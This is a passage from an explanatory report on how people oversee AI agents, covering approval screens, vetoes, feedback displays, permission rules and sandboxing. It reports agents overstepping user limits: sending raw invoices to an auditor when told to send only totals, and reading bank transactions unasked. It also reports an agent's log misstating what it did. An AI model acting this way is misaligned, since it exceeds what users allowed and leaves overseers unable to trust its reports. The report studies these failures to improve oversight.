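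An AI's stated confidence also affects how confident people are in their own decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI expressed high certainty and 5.6 when it expressed low certainty. The type of explanation made no difference. The effect is small, but it would raise people's confidence even when the AI was confidently mistaken.

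General warnings are not a reliable remedy. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a 400-person experiment that tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighted uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. All three made people accept wrong advice less often in at least some versions, but they generally did not improve the balance between accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

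### Decide to Act: what an approval screen should show

Many AI agents ask for permission before they send a file or spend money, but the request can look harmless even when the action is not. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoices into a report, then asks to send it to the auditor in a request where both the recipient and the file name look fine.

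They gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and 12 requests each, half of them harmful.

| Approval screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's original limits and a log of all steps added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
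| Same facts, reorganised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Adding facts produced most of the improvement but also lengthened each decision by 22 seconds. The last screen linked the relevant steps and stated their combined result, for example that the report contained raw invoice rows, without adding facts. People decided about five seconds faster with it than with the log. They also approved fewer harmful requests, but with only 20 people per screen, the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points could be due to chance. The last screen did no better than the log when the harm depended on several linked steps.

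Twelve decisions in 20 minutes are too few to show how carefully someone reads the two-hundredth request. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, some of which were also among those 80, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

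### Making people think first, or letting them veto

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this along with two related designs, one that delayed the AI's suggestion and one that showed it only on request. Taken together, the three designs made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions than ordinary explanations did. However, people gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings.

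If staff had to write their own options before seeing the tool's, they would lose all 18 minutes that the tool saved in the 60-minute planning cycle. Asking them only for a first choice and one reason would be quicker but might prompt less thought.

The kind of thinking an interface prompts also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks, some of which contained a planted error. People who answered questions about a plan's assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans. Those who answered questions about what would happen if a step changed accepted the most, even though people found these questions more helpful. These two groups differed significantly, but the assumptions group did not do significantly better than a group that answered no questions. The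 study is therefore weak evidence for asking about assumptions, but a good reason not to choose a design by how helpful people find it.

A *time-limited veto* (level 6 on the ten-level scale) differs from approval (level 5) only when nobody responds, because the action then goes ahead instead of lapsing. If people review equally well in both cases, the formula for confidence thresholds also applies here, and the veto does less harm if the machine's reliability is above *W ÷ (W + M)*, where *W* is the harm of a wrong action and *M* is the harm of failing to take a right one. If the dispatch program is right 90% of the time, the veto does less harm unless a wrong dispatch is at least nine times as bad as a missed one. The veto seems sensible for dispatch because a dispatcher can recall an engine, but it would be a poor choice for most missile launches.

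This formula must use the machine's reliability on the requests that go unanswered, which probably come on the busiest nights and may be harder than average. People may also read less carefully when they can let an action through by doing nothing. None of the experiments above compared approval with a veto, so they can't show how large that effect is.

### Act to Observe: showing what happened

After a machine acts, someone has to find out whether the action worked. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use an agent that works in a web browser. One participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a food order, but the cart held only two. Where possible, feedback should come from the result itself. In the dispatch room, a message that the program has alerted Engine 4 is weaker evidence than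 a signal that Engine 4 is moving.

The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements, marked each one as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant screenshot. Twelve people each reviewed four finished tasks with this display and four with the ordinary log. They judged 37 of 48 results correctly with the display and 35 of 48 with the log. When they spotted a wrong result, they took 230 seconds on average with the display and 271 with the log. But when they accepted a wrong result, their average confidence was higher with the display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

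The green check marks may be part of the cause, because the display marked a requirement as met even when the agent had recorded that wrongly. The numbers are rough with so few people, but a display that speeds up review can also make mistakes look more convincing.

A stronger result supports earlier feedback. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared checks at chosen points during a task with a single check at the end. The 48 participants finished 13.5% faster with the earlier checks, and 39 preferred them.

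Extra checks can save time by reducing how much work an agent must repeat after an error. Suppose an agent makes one error in a 30-step task, equally likely at any step, and must redo every step from the error to the next check. With one check at the end, it repeats 15.5 steps on average. With a check every ten steps, it repeats 5.5. The benefit shrinks as agents make fewer mistakes. Steps that nobody can undo need a check beforehand.

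### Giving the machine goals, corrections and limits

People also have to make themselves clear to the machine. Gao and colleagues note that in a 2018 revision of the transparency model, people and machines share their goals, reasoning and expectations with each other.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measured how much agents that operate a computer improve with clearer instructions and feedback. GPT-5 completed 57.6% of tasks with the original instructions and 68.1% with clarified ones. It completed 73.0% when it received specific feedback after a failure and tried again. Feedback raised another model, Kimi, from 50.8% to 72.7%.

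These figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast of results with real users. The simulated user that wrote the feedback could see the agent's record and the test's marking, whereas a real user must first notice that something is wrong. People also leave out facts at the start, as many did in Bean and colleagues' medical experiment. An agent can ask clarifying questions before it begins, but *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) reports that earlier research on planning with an agent found both clearer tasks and more mental effort for users.

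Conveying limits to an agent is harder than it looks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated agent for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions. One group decided on every action and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. A second group, which decided only on the actions that an AI reviewer passed to it, blocked 53.9%. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never", and blocked only about 40%.

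The "never" rules stopped all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered, so the rules were not the main problem. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw. The group that reviewed each action individually approved only 40%. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, but the experiment can't confirm this.

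Yan also added people to the third group without random assignment, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call the user had not requested but might well have welcomed.

### Better screens, more automation or more training?

Reorganising the facts on an approval screen and checking a task partway through both saved time in these experiments, so they are sensible changes to try first. Opening sources, reading full logs and answering first all take longer, so they are better suited to a planning staff with minutes to spare than to a crew with only seconds.

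When a limit can be stated exactly, having software enforce it may work better than any screen. Hossain and colleagues also tested software that tracked where each file's contents came from and automatically blocked forbidden or unclear actions. For one agent, it cut the share of harmful actions carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. This was a separate test without human reviewers, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 24.2% on their best approval screen.

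Yan's experiment supports the same conclusion. The AI reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to people, along with three that the task required, and people approved the unrequested ones 46% of the time. Automatically refusing all ten would have stopped every unrequested action but also blocked three of the 11 required ones. Whether that would be better depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

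Automation can also save people's attention for the decisions that need it. According to an Anthropic figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), letting the company's coding agent, Claude Code, act freely inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off area of the computer, cut permission prompts by 84%. The sandbox protects the user only if somebody has set its boundaries correctly.

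Where a mistake would be serious and nobody can write an exact rule for the decision, it may be better to have the machine do less. In Rovira's battlefield experiment, an unranked list did less harm than a recommendation when the machine was wrong. Adding an explanation to a recommendation has not yet been shown to reduce that harm reliably.

Military leaders often put more weight on training. Former US Air Force secretary Frank Kendall expects simulations and exercises to be key to building trust between operators and uncrewed aircraft (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Practice may well help, but more trust is only an improvement if operators also learn when to withhold it. The experiments above did not test training against a new interface, and the two can overlap. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people practised fractions with an AI assistant,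 and feedback on their own thinking made them leave less of the work to the assistant.

The fire service could combine the two by using its new screen in drills that include wrong recommendations. In one drill, the map might show an engine at its station when it is across town, so that dispatchers get used to calling the crew before relying on the map.
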